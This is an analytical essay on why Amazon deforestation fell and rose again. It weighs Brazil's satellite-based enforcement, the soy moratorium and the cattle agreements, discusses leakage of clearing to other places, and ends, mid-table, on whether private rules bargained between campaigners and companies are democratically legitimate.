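In 2004 the federal government launched an action plan against Amazon deforestation. Its main tool was DETER, a system in which INPE compares recent satellite images with older ones and alerts Ibama, the federal environmental police, to new clearings. Ibama had previously relied on a telephone hotline, its own intelligence and helicopter flights that put its officers at risk. The alerts helped because they were fast. Offenders often left their fines unpaid, but officers who arrived during the clearing could seize or destroy their tractors, whereas officers who arrived months later might find an empty field and nobody to charge.

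The government also created new reserves and recognised more indigenous lands. This removed a motive for clearing that land, since nobody could hope to gain title to it afterwards.

Soy traders acted two years after the plan began. In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking the American companies Cargill, Bunge and ADM to Amazon deforestation. By July two Brazilian trade associations, whose members bought about 90 per cent of the soy grown in the Amazon, had announced a two-year moratorium on buying soy grown on land cleared after that month. They later moved the cut-off date to July 2008 and kept renewing the moratorium until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

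The government then concentrated on the places with the most clearing. A decree of December 2007 allowed it to single out municipalities for special attention, and the government issued its first blacklist in 2008. According to Assunção, Gandour and Rocha's *(Deter)ring Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, an early draft of their study, Ibama then focused on the listed municipalities, landowners there faced stricter licensing, and mayors lost political standing. A second decree, in July 2008, made penalties quicker to impose and required the government to publish the names of landowners whose land was under embargo. In the same year the Central Bank restricted farm credit for landowners who broke forest rules.

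The 2009 cattle agreements resulted from both public and private pressure. Greenpeace campaigned against the brands that bought Amazon beef and leather, while federal prosecutors in the state of Pará sued ranchers and slaughterhouses. Many slaughterhouses then signed agreements with the prosecutors not to buy from farms where forest had been cleared illegally, though ranchers could still sell cattle through farms that nobody checked.

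Crop prices can help to explain why forest clearing began to fall, but not why it stayed low. Soy prices fell after 2004, which made new fields less profitable, and then rose steeply in 2007 and 2008. Clearing rose slightly in 2008, but it reached its lowest point in 2012, when soy was expensive again.

The timing of the decline limits how much of it any one measure can explain. By the official count, clearing fell to about 19,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2005 and to about 14,300 in the year to July 2006. More than half of the eventual fall came before the soy moratorium started, and more than a third before DETER left its experimental phase in mid-2005. Lower prices, the first new reserves and ordinary policing therefore probably caused much of the early decline.

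### Measuring enforcement with clouds

A simple comparison of fines and clearing can make enforcement look ineffective, because Ibama sends its officers where people are cutting down forest. Places with many fines therefore also tend to have a lot of clearing, just as cities with more crime may employ more police. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha found almost no relation between fines and clearing when they ran this comparison on 521 Amazon municipalities.

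Researchers used cloud cover to study the effect of enforcement because they needed something that changed where officers went without otherwise affecting how much forest people cleared. DETER's satellite could not photograph the ground through cloud, so INPE issued no alerts for clouded areas. If two municipalities have the same amount of illegal clearing but clouds hide one of them for more of the year, Ibama will receive fewer alerts about that one and send fewer officers there. If clearing there is higher the following year, the smaller number of officers is a likely reason.

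Clouds also bring rain, which can delay clearing or change what a farm earns, so the researchers adjusted for rainfall and temperature. They also adjusted for clouds in the separate images INPE uses to calculate the yearly total. A rise of 10 percentage points in a municipality's cloud cover reduced fines by 5.6 per cent in the same year. Cloud cover in the year before or after had no clear effect, which suggests that the link with fines does not merely reflect a lasting difference between cloudy and clear places.

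Assunção and colleagues estimate that raising enforcement by 50 per cent reduces clearing by 25 per cent the following year. This is good evidence that enforcement worked, but the size of the effect is uncertain, since their margin of error ranges from a reduction of about 2 per cent to one of about 48 per cent.

They then estimated how much forest Brazil would have lost with less enforcement. The municipalities in the study lost 69,500 square kilometres from 2007 to 2016. They would have lost 279,000 if Ibama had issued only as many fines as it did before DETER, and 338,000 if there had been no enforcement at all. By the published study's estimate, better enforcement saved about 210,000 square kilometres of forest, an area nearly as large as Great Britain.

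That figure is probably too high. A loss of 279,000 square kilometres in ten years means 27,900 a year, so clearing would have had to continue at its 2004 level for a decade. In that case, the reserves, the soy moratorium and the cattle agreements would have prevented almost nothing. The calculation also extrapolates beyond the evidence from cloud cover. A typical difference in cloud cover changed the number of fines by about a quarter, but the scenarios assume much larger changes, up to having no fines at all.

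The early draft estimated that increased enforcement saved about 53,000 square kilometres of forest in 433 municipalities from 2007 to 2011. That is 10,600 a year, half the yearly rate in the published version. The figure of 60,000 square kilometres sometimes quoted for this period comes from an earlier study, cited in the draft, of all the conservation policies of the late 2000s. If the two estimates were comparable, the policies other than enforcement would together have saved only 7,000 square kilometres.

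Even the lower estimate is large relative to the cost of enforcement. The full budgets of Ibama and INPE, which also cover work outside the Amazon, came to $6.85 billion over the period of the published study. No campaign group could raise that much, so a campaign that persuades a government to use its own inspectors can be worth far more than it costs.

### Isolating the soy moratorium

The soy moratorium applied to one crop in one region, which makes its effect easier to separate from that of federal policy. It covered only the Amazon biome, where the natural vegetation is mostly rainforest. The federal plan covered the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that also includes part of the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna. The boundary between the two biomes runs through states and municipalities. Farmers on both sides were under the same federal plan and often the same local officials, but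 only those on the rainforest side had to comply with the moratorium.

Researchers used satellite records for about 280,000 forested points to compare how clearing changed in the Amazon biome and the Cerrado after the soy moratorium began in 2006. On land suitable for soy, the yearly rate of clearing fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon. Closer attention from inspectors, or some other change, might have contributed to this difference, so the researchers made the same comparison on land unsuitable for soy, where the moratorium should have mattered little. There, the rate fell by only 0.13 points more in the Amazon, 0.57 points less than the gap on soy-suitable land. Using a single model that included all the land, the researchers estimated that the moratorium reduced the yearly rate of clearing by 0.66 points, give or take 0.32.

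This amounts to about 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved over the moratorium's first decade, give or take 9,000. Clearing on the affected land was 35 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports the same percentage from an article published in *Science* in July 2026.

The estimate could still be too high. The method removes the effect of enforcement that fell equally on the whole Amazon, or equally on soy land in both biomes, but not the effect of enforcement aimed specifically at soy farms in the rainforest. Ibama had reason to watch those farms because Greenpeace had just drawn attention to them. However, clearing in the two biomes followed similar trends before 2006 and diverged only after the traders made their promise.

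The moratorium's 35 per cent reduction in clearing is impressive for a promise that campaigners won within three months of publishing a report, but it applies only to land where soy will grow. The 18,000 square kilometres of avoided clearing average 1,800 a year, while annual clearing across the region fell by about 23,300 square kilometres between 2004 and 2012. On these figures, the moratorium accounts for less than a tenth of the decline. Even on soy land in the Amazon, it accounts for about a quarter of the fall in the rate of clearing.

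### Comparing Brazil with its neighbours

Both methods compare places within Brazil, so neither rules out world markets as the cause of most of the decline. Robin Burgess, Francisco Costa and Benjamin Olken addressed this problem in *The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Fortune* (2019) by comparing forest just inside Brazil's border with forest just outside it. Soil, climate and the world price of beef are much the same on both sides, but laws and policing differ.

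Between 2001 and 2005, the Brazilian side of the border lost forest more than three times as fast as the other side. In 2006 the difference disappeared. A fall in world prices should have slowed clearing on both sides, so it does not easily explain why the gap closed. The government's measures are a more likely explanation than the soy traders' moratorium, because the moratorium was only beginning in 2006 and much of the border is too remote for soy.

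The border comparison cannot show which government measure worked, because reserves, satellite alerts and police raids all stop at the border. Remote border forests may also respond differently to these measures than the southern and eastern edges of the Amazon, where farmers and ranchers did most of the clearing.

Daniel Nepstad and colleagues considered more of the possible causes in *Slowing Amazon Deforestation Through Public Policy and Interventions in Beef and Soy Supply Chains* (2014), including the beef agreements and the reserves, which the other studies mostly leave out. They compared the timing of the main policies, promises and price changes with the record of clearing, and concluded that law enforcement, credit restrictions, reserves, and the soy and beef agreements all appeared to have contributed. They also gave some credit to weaker demand for newly cleared land. Their conclusions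 rely on judgement, and they did not estimate how much each cause contributed. They warned that the supply-chain agreements depended precariously on how companies managed their own risks.

### Why the estimates cannot be added up

It is tempting to put the numerical estimates side by side and work out what share of the decline belongs to each policy.

| What the estimate credits | Years | Clearing avoided (km²) | Average per year (km²) |
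| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increased enforcement, early draft | 2007–2011 | 53,000 | 10,600 |
| Increased enforcement, published version | 2007–2016 | about 210,000 | about 21,000 |
| Soy moratorium | 2006–2016 | 18,000 | 1,800 |

The estimates cover different years and different land, and none covers the steep fall of 2004 to 2006. They also use different counterfactuals. The enforcement study estimates what would have happened with fewer fines while the moratorium remained in place, and the moratorium study estimates what would have happened without the traders' promise while Ibama kept policing.

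The policies also depended on each other, which makes their effects harder to separate. The traders had no way of their own to find out who had cleared forest. A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies laid maps of soy fields over INPE's deforestation maps, and could then use the government's rural land register to identify a field's owner. The traders checked the resulting list before buying soy. Because some farms were unregistered and the working group did not monitor every district, researchers could compare outcomes with and without each check in the states of Mato Grosso and Pará.

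| What applied to the land | Change in yearly clearing (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Moratorium only | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| Land register only | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Moratorium and land register | −1.15 |
| Moratorium and monitoring by the working group | −1.14 |
| Moratorium, land register and monitoring | −1.53 |

The moratorium and the land register each had almost no effect alone, but together they reduced clearing by more than a percentage point a year. Any division of the credit between them is therefore arbitrary, because it depends on which is counted first. If the register is counted first, adding the moratorium changes the effect from −0.05 to −1.15 points, so the moratorium appears to account for 1.10 points. If the moratorium is counted first, the register appears to account for 0.99. These shares add up to 2.09 points, almost twice the actual reduction.

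These figures probably exaggerate how well the combination worked, because landowners who registered early may already have intended to obey the law. They are still the clearest evidence from Brazil that private promises and public regulation worked better together. The traders' promise had no detectable effect where neither the working group nor the state could link a cleared field to a farm, so campaigners who win the same promise in a country without satellite maps or a land register should expect less from it.

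The government's measures overlapped as well. *Optimal Environmental Targeting in the Amazon Rainforest* (Assunção, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect of the 2008 blacklist on the municipalities it named. But the blacklist worked partly by sending Ibama to those municipalities, so adding its effect to that of enforcement would count some of the agency's effect twice. *Estimating the Value of Near-Real-Time Satellite Information for Monitoring Deforestation* (Mullan, Biggs and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats DETER's alerts as supporting the action plan, the reserves and the Forest Code, rather than as a separate policy.

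Private buyers also made the government's sanctions more costly. According to the early draft of the DETER study, companies imposed their own economic penalties on blacklisted municipalities. Landowners on the public embargo list risked losing customers as well as paying a fine.

None of these studies estimates what campaigners contributed. The link between Greenpeace's report and the moratorium is unusually direct, but the federal plan had many origins. Assunção and colleagues write that Brazil launched the plan in response to rising international pressure, some of which came from environmental groups. If campaigners helped bring about both the moratorium and the plan, comparing the two policies doesn't show which campaign was the better use of their money.

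### The rise after 2012 and the fall since 2023

Public and private measures both strengthened between 2004 and 2012, so researchers needed variation in cloud cover and comparisons across geographic boundaries to separate their effects. Over the following decade, the main private commitment stayed in place while the government's weakened and then recovered.

Clearing more than doubled between 2012 and 2019, to about 9,800 square kilometres a year. The soy traders' moratorium and the cattle agreements remained in force throughout. Burgess, Costa and Olken found that from 2014 Brazil's side of the border again lost forest faster than its neighbours' side, during an economic crisis and a period of weaker commitment to environmental rules.

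The worst years came under President Jair Bolsonaro, who held office from 2019 to 2022. ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026) reports that clearing rose by about 60 per cent and destroyed more than 45,000 square kilometres of forest in those four years. His government shelved the 2004 plan and stopped penalising landowners for illegal clearing detected by satellite. But he was not responsible for the whole rise, because the official count had already reached about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018, when the plan was still in operation.

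Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had launched the plan in his first term, revived it when he returned to office in January 2023. His government restored the satellite-based penalties and brought back officials who had designed the original policy. *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai ao menor nível em 11 anos* (Porto, 2026) reports that clearing fell to 5,796 square kilometres in the year to July 2025. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) announced that it fell to 3,335 the following year, the lowest figure since records began. That is 71 per cent less than before Lula took office.

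Other explanations for the recent fall are weak. Brazilian farming was setting production and export records, so demand for its products had not collapsed. The forest is not running out either, since *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that about four-fifths of it is still standing. INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* reports that clearing in the Cerrado also reached a record low, after falling by 23.8 per cent in a year. The deforestation figures make the forest seem in better condition than it is, because they leave out damage from fire, drought and logging, which affects about 40 per cent of the Amazon and has recently spread faster than clear-cutting.

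Deforestation across the Amazon has therefore followed the government's willingness to enforce the law much more closely than it has followed companies' promises. This supports the view that campaigners should seek law first, though they also have to keep it enforced, since Bolsonaro weakened the Forest Code without repealing it.

The moratorium may still have protected soy districts while enforcement was weak. *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode acelerar desmatamento na Amazônia* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that between 2009 and 2022 clearing fell by 69 per cent in the municipalities the moratorium monitored, while the area planted with soy in the Amazon grew by 344 per cent. Growers evidently planted most of their new fields on land that was already cleared. However, this is a simple before-and-after comparison, and soy districts may have had less accessible forest left than the places where clearing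 increased.

Political pressure eventually weakened the private agreement too. States that grow much of Brazil's soy passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part in the moratorium, and the major traders left it in January 2026. Sá Pessoa reports that in August Brazil's Supreme Court upheld those laws but also ruled that the voluntary agreement was constitutional.

The record low in clearing in the year the traders withdrew does not show that the moratorium had become unnecessary. Only the last six or seven months of INPE's year came after their departure, and farmers who decide to clear forest for soy need time to prepare the land. The July article in *Science* projects that ending the moratorium could cause the loss of another 1.4 million hectares (14,000 square kilometres) over ten years. Cardoso (2026), in *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia*,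 notes that the article's researchers include staff of WWF and Greenpeace, which have long supported the moratorium. He gives the increase as 14 per cent above historical rates, which implies a baseline of about 10,000 square kilometres a year, three times the present level. The extra clearing might be smaller if enforcement stays strong.

But enforcement cannot fully replace the moratorium. Landowners in the Amazon may legally clear up to 20 per cent of their property, while the traders refused soy from any newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. The *Science* article estimates that an area the size of Portugal is now open to legal clearing. Ibama cannot fine anyone for clearing this land, so protecting it would require either a stricter law or buyers willing to refuse the soy again.

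## Leakage to firms and places that campaigns do not reach

The soy moratorium saved about 18,000 square kilometres of Amazon forest in its first decade, but that figure leaves out any forest that people cleared elsewhere because of the moratorium. Leakage is harm that a rule shifts to firms, places or products it does not cover. Campaigners who count only the forest that a company's promise covers may overstate what they have achieved.

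The leakage rate is the increase in harm outside a rule divided by the reduction inside it. Suppose a commitment saves 100 hectares on the farms it covers, and people clear 40 hectares elsewhere because of it. The leakage rate is 40 per cent and the net saving is 60 hectares. At a rate of 100 per cent the commitment saves nothing, and above that it increases total clearing.

Leakage is hard to measure because it includes only the clearing that a commitment caused. If people cleared 200 hectares outside the commitment and would have cleared 160 anyway, the leakage is 40 hectares. Satellite images show the 200, but researchers have to estimate the 160.

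### How harm gets around a commitment

A farmer whose usual buyer promises to refuse crops from newly cleared land can sell them to a buyer without a brand to protect. Suppose a district grows 100 tonnes of soy, 30 of them on newly cleared land. If the traders who made the promise buy 60 tonnes, they can buy only from older fields and leave the rest to other traders, which keeps the promise but saves no forest. If the traders who made the promise wanted 90 tonnes, the others would buy only 10, so at least 20 tonnes from the newly cleared land would go unsold.

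Production can also move to other land. Balmford, Ball and colleagues, in *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak*, distinguish two ways this happens. In activity-shifting leakage, a rule stops people from farming or logging in one place, so they do it in another. In market leakage, the rule reduces supply and raises the price, so other producers, who may never have heard of the rule, expand production, sometimes in another country and after a delay.

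Sometimes one product takes over land already cleared for another. A soy grower who cannot plant on newly cleared land may buy old pasture instead. The soy then passes every check, even though the rancher who sold the pasture may clear forest to replace it. Trase, which tracks trade in farm goods, reports that 4.2 million hectares of native vegetation in the Amazon became pasture between 2008 and 2018. Brazil's total pasture area barely changed, because crops, mostly soy, were taking over old pasture. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but ranchers had their own reasons to expand, so it does not show how much of the clearing soy growers caused.

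Finally, a producer can pass goods through a compliant supplier. Cattle are often born on one farm and sold to another for fattening. If the slaughterhouse checks only the second farm, a rancher who has cleared forest can still sell calves to a neighbour with a clean record, a practice known as cattle laundering.

### Why small rules leak proportionally more

Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, show what determines market leakage when a rule ends logging in some forests and buyers do not care where their timber comes from. If logging does the same harm everywhere, the leakage rate is

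e / (e + E(1 + φ))

where e is the percentage by which other suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent, E is the percentage by which buyers cut back, and φ is the supply that the rule removes as a proportion of the remaining supply. Leakage is high when other suppliers can expand easily and buyers will not go without. With e and E both set at 1, the rate depends only on the size of the rule:

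| Share of the market that the rule removes | φ | Leakage rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 0.1 | 48% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 9% |

The leakage rate falls as the rule covers more suppliers because fewer remain outside to replace the supply it removes. Campaigners who win over a single small company therefore cannot assume that its leakage is negligible. If buyers responded half as strongly to the price, the rate in the first row would rise to 65 per cent.

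The formula probably exaggerates market leakage from promises such as the soy moratorium. Farmers could keep growing soy on land that was already cleared, so the moratorium took less supply off the market than a logging ban of the same size would have.

### Ranchers in the Amazon

Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, found that leakage cancelled the agreements' benefits in Mato Grosso and Pará. Slaughterhouses came under the agreements at different times, some because a signatory company bought them. The researchers used these differences in timing to estimate how the agreements changed forest clearing between 2007 and 2015.

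On ranches that joined the government's land register early, the agreements reduced deforestation by about 6 per cent. Buyers could check registered ranches for clearing, which gave the ranch owners a reason to stop. On ranches that registered later, clearing rose enough to offset the reduction, a leakage rate of about 100 per cent. The result does not show whether the same ranchers moved their clearing to unregistered land or other ranchers cleared more instead.

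Laundering is another likely reason the agreements achieved so little. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (2022) reports that ranches selling directly to the monitored meatpackers reduced clearing, but that laundering through such ranches was widespread. Researchers who matched property maps with records of cattle movements from 2013 to 2018 found that slaughterhouses with agreements had links to 88 per cent of the 94,000 properties they assessed in the two states. If these companies checked their whole supply chains, they could therefore influence most ranches there.

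Soy traders had a similar gap in their checks. Only 45 per cent of them wrote the moratorium's cut-off date into contracts with indirect suppliers, according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*. In 2018, farmers were growing soy on 882 square kilometres of land cleared after that date.

### Across the edge of the Amazon

Farmers could avoid the soy and cattle agreements by expanding in the Cerrado, where companies did not apply them in practice. Moffette and Gibbs (2017) looked for this displacement in Mato Grosso in *Environmental Policies, Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage*, a draft of a study they published later. They expected displaced farming to concentrate near the boundary between the Amazon and the Cerrado, where a company with land in the Amazon could share machinery and trucks between farms. So they compared changes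 within 100 kilometres of the boundary with changes farther into the Cerrado, using data from 2001 to 2013.

After the soy moratorium began, the area of soy near the boundary grew by 31 per cent relative to the rest of the Cerrado. Most of the new soy was planted on old pasture, and clearing did not rise. After the cattle agreements of 2009, the cattle herd near the boundary grew by 24.6 per cent relative to the rest, and clearing rose by 12.7 per cent. Moffette and Gibbs conclude that soy growers had already taken much of the available pasture, so ranchers who moved out of the Amazon had to compete for land and cleared more of it. The published version, *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, reaches the same conclusion.

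The draft's estimates in hectares are less convincing than its percentages. It estimates the displaced soy at about 850,000 hectares, but by its own averages, soy near the boundary grew by only about 460,000 hectares between 2005 and 2013. Its figure for the extra clearing, 10,700 hectares, appears to be a yearly amount. Moffette and Gibbs did not estimate how much forest the cattle agreements saved inside the Amazon, so their result does not give a leakage rate.

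Some companies shifted their own purchases across the boundary. Moffette and Gibbs cite evidence that, in Mato Grosso, the meatpacker JBS bought less from ranches with deforestation in the Amazon and more from such ranches in the Cerrado.

Gibbs and the other researchers who measured the soy moratorium's effect also found no sign that it had pushed clearing across the boundary. In *Success in the Amazon* (Tasoff 2020), Gibbs explains that soy growers probably did not drive ranchers into the Amazon forest, partly because the cattle agreements discouraged it. This is compatible with her work with Moffette, since ranchers who could not clear forest in the Amazon had more reason to look for land outside it. But both studies compare land near the boundary with land farther away, so neither would have detected displaced clearing that was spread evenly across the Cerrado.

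Comparing whole states captures more distant effects but makes their cause harder to establish. Mongabay's *Saving the Amazon has come at the cost of Cerrado deforestation* (2018) describes a study of Pará, in the Amazon, and Tocantins, in the Cerrado. Between 2003 and 2015 the yearly deforestation rate fell from 7.8 to 2.5 per cent in Pará and rose from 0.36 to 0.8 per cent in Tocantins. The study attributes part of Pará's improvement to farms moving to Tocantins, but new roads or cheap land could have drawn farmers there anyway.

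### Soy in the rest of Brazil and abroad

Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used an economic model of world trade to account for distant effects. They simulated 2011 to 2016 with and without the soy moratorium. In the main simulation, farmers stopped clearing forest for crops only in municipalities where traders who had joined the moratorium bought at least 75 per cent of the exported soy.

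In the model, the moratorium saved 409,000 hectares in those municipalities but led people to clear another 104,000 hectares in the rest of the Amazon, 67,000 in the Cerrado, 44,000 elsewhere in Brazil and about 13,000 abroad. The leakage rate was 53 per cent within Brazil and 3 per cent abroad, leaving a net saving of 180,000 hectares. If the same rates applied to the 18,000 square kilometres saved in the moratorium's first decade, the net saving would be about 8,000 square kilometres.

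Little clearing moved abroad because American farmers replaced most of the lost soy. Brazil and the United States compete mainly for Chinese buyers, and American farmers could expand on existing farmland. Villoria and colleagues warn that the result may differ for other crops. Oil palm, for example, grows mostly in climates that also support rainforest, so replacing lost production is more likely to involve clearing forest.

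The model's estimate of leakage within Brazil rests on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices, not on observations of where they went, so it is weaker evidence than a measured change would be. The estimate is still useful because satellite studies that compare neighbouring places cannot detect the effect of a price change that reaches all of them.

### Land around certified oil palm

Certification can also affect uncertified land. In *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020) studied certification by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil in Kalimantan. Because oil palm growers sell their fruit to nearby mills, the researchers tested whether clearing in each patch of forest changed as the certified share of surrounding milling capacity rose. They also tested whether clearing changed with the share of each company's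 plantations that was certified.

The effect depended on how the government had zoned the land. In the official forest estate, where growing oil palm is largely illegal, certification saved about 49 square kilometres of forest outside certified plantations by 2016. On land zoned for farming, which also contains natural forest, certification led to the loss of about 46 square kilometres. Heilmayr and colleagues suggest that certified mills asked suppliers to prove that their fruit came from legal land, and that small farmers responded by clearing forest where it was legal.

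A leakage rate can easily mislead because it depends on which land is counted. Certification saved 28 square kilometres of forest inside certified plantations, so counting only the loss on farmland gives a rate of more than 160 per cent. If the forest estate is counted as well, the effect outside the plantations was a small gain, which could easily be due to chance. Even by the researchers' highest estimate, certification prevented less than 2 per cent of the 14,432 square kilometres of forest loss in Kalimantan's oil palm concessions after 2009.

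Companies' own promises now cover much more palm oil than certification does. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies that had pledged zero deforestation owned about 83 per cent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia by 2020. The Roundtable certifies only about a fifth of world production.

Yet Stigler and colleagues found no additional effect from these promises in Indonesia. On plantations whose mills belonged to committed companies, yearly clearing for oil palm fell from about 7 per cent of the forest before 2013 to 0.5 per cent in 2018–2020. It fell by almost the same amount on plantations linked to companies without commitments. The researchers attribute the general decline to economic conditions and government policy.

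Refiners' promises could also reduce clearing by growers who supply uncommitted refiners. Only about half of the links between refiners and mills lasted from one year to the next, so these growers might avoid clearing in order to sell to a committed refiner later. Comparing them with growers who supply committed refiners would then understate the promises' effect.

### Leakage from public rules

Laws and government programmes also cause leakage. From the late 1980s the US government cut timber sales from its forests in the west. In *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets*, Wear and Murray (2004) used a model of the timber and lumber markets to estimate that the cuts had raised lumber prices by about 15 per cent by the mid-1990s. Producers in the southern United States and Canada sold more, at the higher price. Balmford and colleagues report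 from the same study that the cuts reduced the yearly harvest in the Pacific Northwest by about 2.1 billion board feet and increased it elsewhere in North America by 1.7 billion, a leakage rate of about 81 per cent. This is higher than the rate Villoria and colleagues estimated for the soy traders' promise.

However, this rate measures timber, and cutting a pine plantation does less damage than cutting an ancient forest. If the replacement logging did a quarter as much harm per board foot, the leakage rate for harm would be only about 20 per cent. Leakage might be higher when measured by area. CINTRAFOR's *Global forestry impacts of reducing softwood supplies from North America* found that loggers elsewhere would have to cut a larger area than the restrictions spared to replace even 60 per cent of the timber, presumably because the old forests of the Pacific coast hold more wood per hectare.

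Other public rules have leaked much less. When a federal programme paid American farmers to retire cropland, new planting elsewhere replaced about 20 per cent of the retired area, according to research cited by Murray and colleagues. *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions* found no significant leakage from areas where the government had banned new concessions. But the ban had only a small effect in those areas, so there was little clearing to displace.

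Both public and private rules can push production to places they do not cover, and a government's weak enforcement in one district may attract people who want to clear land. Private rules can leak in more ways, because a farmer can also avoid them by finding a less scrupulous trader or selling through a neighbour. A law against clearing applies no matter who buys the crop.

### What each route can do about it

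Campaigners can try to recruit the remaining buyers. Villoria and colleagues estimated how much forest wider promises would have saved from 2011 to 2016. Each row below includes the moratorium and uses the same 75 per cent threshold.

| Companies that refuse soy from newly cleared land | Share of Brazil's forest covered | Leakage within Brazil | Net forest saved worldwide (hectares) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
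| Moratorium traders, in the Amazon | 10% | 53% | 180,000 |
| Companies with their own pledges, throughout Brazil | 13% | 47% | 288,000 |
| All exporters to the EU | 15% | 43% | 398,000 |
| All exporters to the EU or China | 16% | 43% | 417,000 |

If companies had kept their existing promises across the whole country, the net saving would have been more than half as large again, without any new law. Cattle companies could also gain from applying their promises more widely. SFIAR (2023), a Swiss forum for agricultural research, cites work by Levy and colleagues concluding that this could halve deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. But most of the companies still to be recruited have no brands to protect.

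An import rule applies even to companies that campaigns cannot shame. In the model, a European rule would have saved more than twice as much forest as the moratorium alone. Adding China would have made little difference, because most exporters sell to both markets. This result depends on each company applying the European standard to everything it buys. Companies could instead send soy that meets the standard to Europe and the rest to China. Their incentive to do so has grown as Europe's share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18 per cent in 2011 to 9 per cent in 2017, while China's rose from 68 to 82 per cent. *Projecting global oil palm expansion under zero-deforestation commitments* similarly warns that the expected benefits of palm oil commitments would shrink considerably if markets such as China and India stayed outside them.

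Tracing can stop laundering only if it reaches the farm where the clearing happened. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs recommend monitoring every property in the supply chain and having every slaughterhouse take part. Like the soy traders, meatpackers need public records to check what their suppliers tell them. Tracing cannot detect a rancher who sells pasture to a soy grower and clears forest elsewhere, because the soy does come from old farmland.

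Raising yields on existing farmland addresses the shortage that causes market leakage. Balmford and colleagues describe a project around the Gola rainforest in Sierra Leone that helps farmers grow more cocoa and staple food on the land they already have. They caution that higher yields can also encourage clearing by making farming more profitable, so such help works best alongside a rule that protects the forest.

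Enforcement by the producing country covers every buyer and every crop, so it can deal with leakage that companies cannot see. In Villoria and colleagues' simulation of the soy moratorium, about 94 per cent of the displaced clearing took place inside Brazil, where the national government could have acted on it. Inspectors could have stopped the illegal clearing, but Brazil would also have needed a stricter law for the Cerrado, where landowners may legally clear much more of their property than in the Amazon.

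## Whether rules bargained between campaigners and companies are democratically legitimate

Under the soy moratorium, traders refused soy from any newly cleared land in the Amazon, including land that Brazilian law allowed the farmer to clear. Brazilians elect the legislators who decide how much forest a landowner must keep, but nobody elected the traders or Greenpeace. Some critics object to such rules even when they save forest. Their argument runs as follows:

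1. Some private rules govern people in much the way that laws do.
2. People should have a say in the rules that govern them.
3. The people who must follow these private rules elect neither the campaigners nor the managers who write them.
4. Therefore these rules lack democratic legitimacy.

People can have a say without electing anyone, for example by joining the body that writes the rule and voting there. The argument therefore also depends on private rule-makers offering no such alternative, which is true of some but not others.

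### A small logger with few buyers

Suppose a small logger in Bolivia sells to a sawmill that supplies a European furniture chain. Campaigners persuade the chain to buy only certified wood, and the sawmill passes the demand on to her. She sells her wood for 100, and certifying it would cost her 8. If a local builder would pay 97 for uncertified wood, she can ignore the rule and lose only 3. If the next-best offer is 50, she has to comply. Whether the rule is closer to an ordinary commercial offer or to a law therefore depends on what other buyers would pay her.

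The claim that private rules govern like laws is much stronger for the soy moratorium than for Home Depot's wood pledge. Home Depot and the companies that followed it sold only a minority of American wood, so most loggers could find other customers. The traders in the moratorium bought nearly all of the Amazon's soy. They could not fine growers or seize their equipment, but a grower whose crop came from newly cleared land had few places to sell it.

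It is widely accepted that people should have a say in the laws that affect them, but nobody expects a vote on what a customer wants to buy. The principle applies to the logger only to the extent that she has no real alternative. If it does apply to her, it probably also applies to others, such as villagers who depend on the forest she cuts, and giving everyone affected a say would not give her a veto.

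A Bolivian voter elects none of the people who write the standard. The sawmill answers to the retail chain, the chain to its customers and shareholders, and the campaigners to their donors. But her vote might not give her much control over forest rules either, since Bolivian officials found them hard to enforce.

### Hussain's conditions

The philosopher Waheed Hussain developed the objection in a 2012 article that asked whether ethical consumerism is an impermissible form of vigilantism. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* describes the puzzle behind it. If shoppers may use their buying power to make companies cut carbon emissions, other shoppers can presumably use theirs against pharmacies that sell products they think immoral. Environmental campaigners cannot simply answer that their cause is better, because the people boycotting pharmacies believe the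 same about theirs.

Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, set out Hussain's reasoning in order to criticise it. He holds that a good outcome does not excuse a bad way of reaching it. If a rich man bribes officials to spend more on health care for the poor, the policy may be an improvement, but the man has still bypassed everyone else. Hussain thinks that because society creates and maintains the power to buy and sell, it can limit how people use that power to change society. In his view, shoppers who buy to make others behave differently should treat their choices as part of the legislative process.

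Hussain would permit such pressure only under six conditions. The soy moratorium meets some of them better than others:

| Hussain's condition | The soy moratorium |
| --- | --- |
| The pressure deprives nobody of basic liberties | Probably met, since growers kept their land and could sell soy from older fields |
| It advances a reasonable conception of the common good | Met |
| The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue | Doubtful, since federal law already set how much forest landowners must keep |
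| A representative and deliberative process guides it | Partly met, since traders, environmental groups and officials met regularly, but without the growers |
| It produces standards and arguments that could become law | Met, with a cut-off date and a method of checking |
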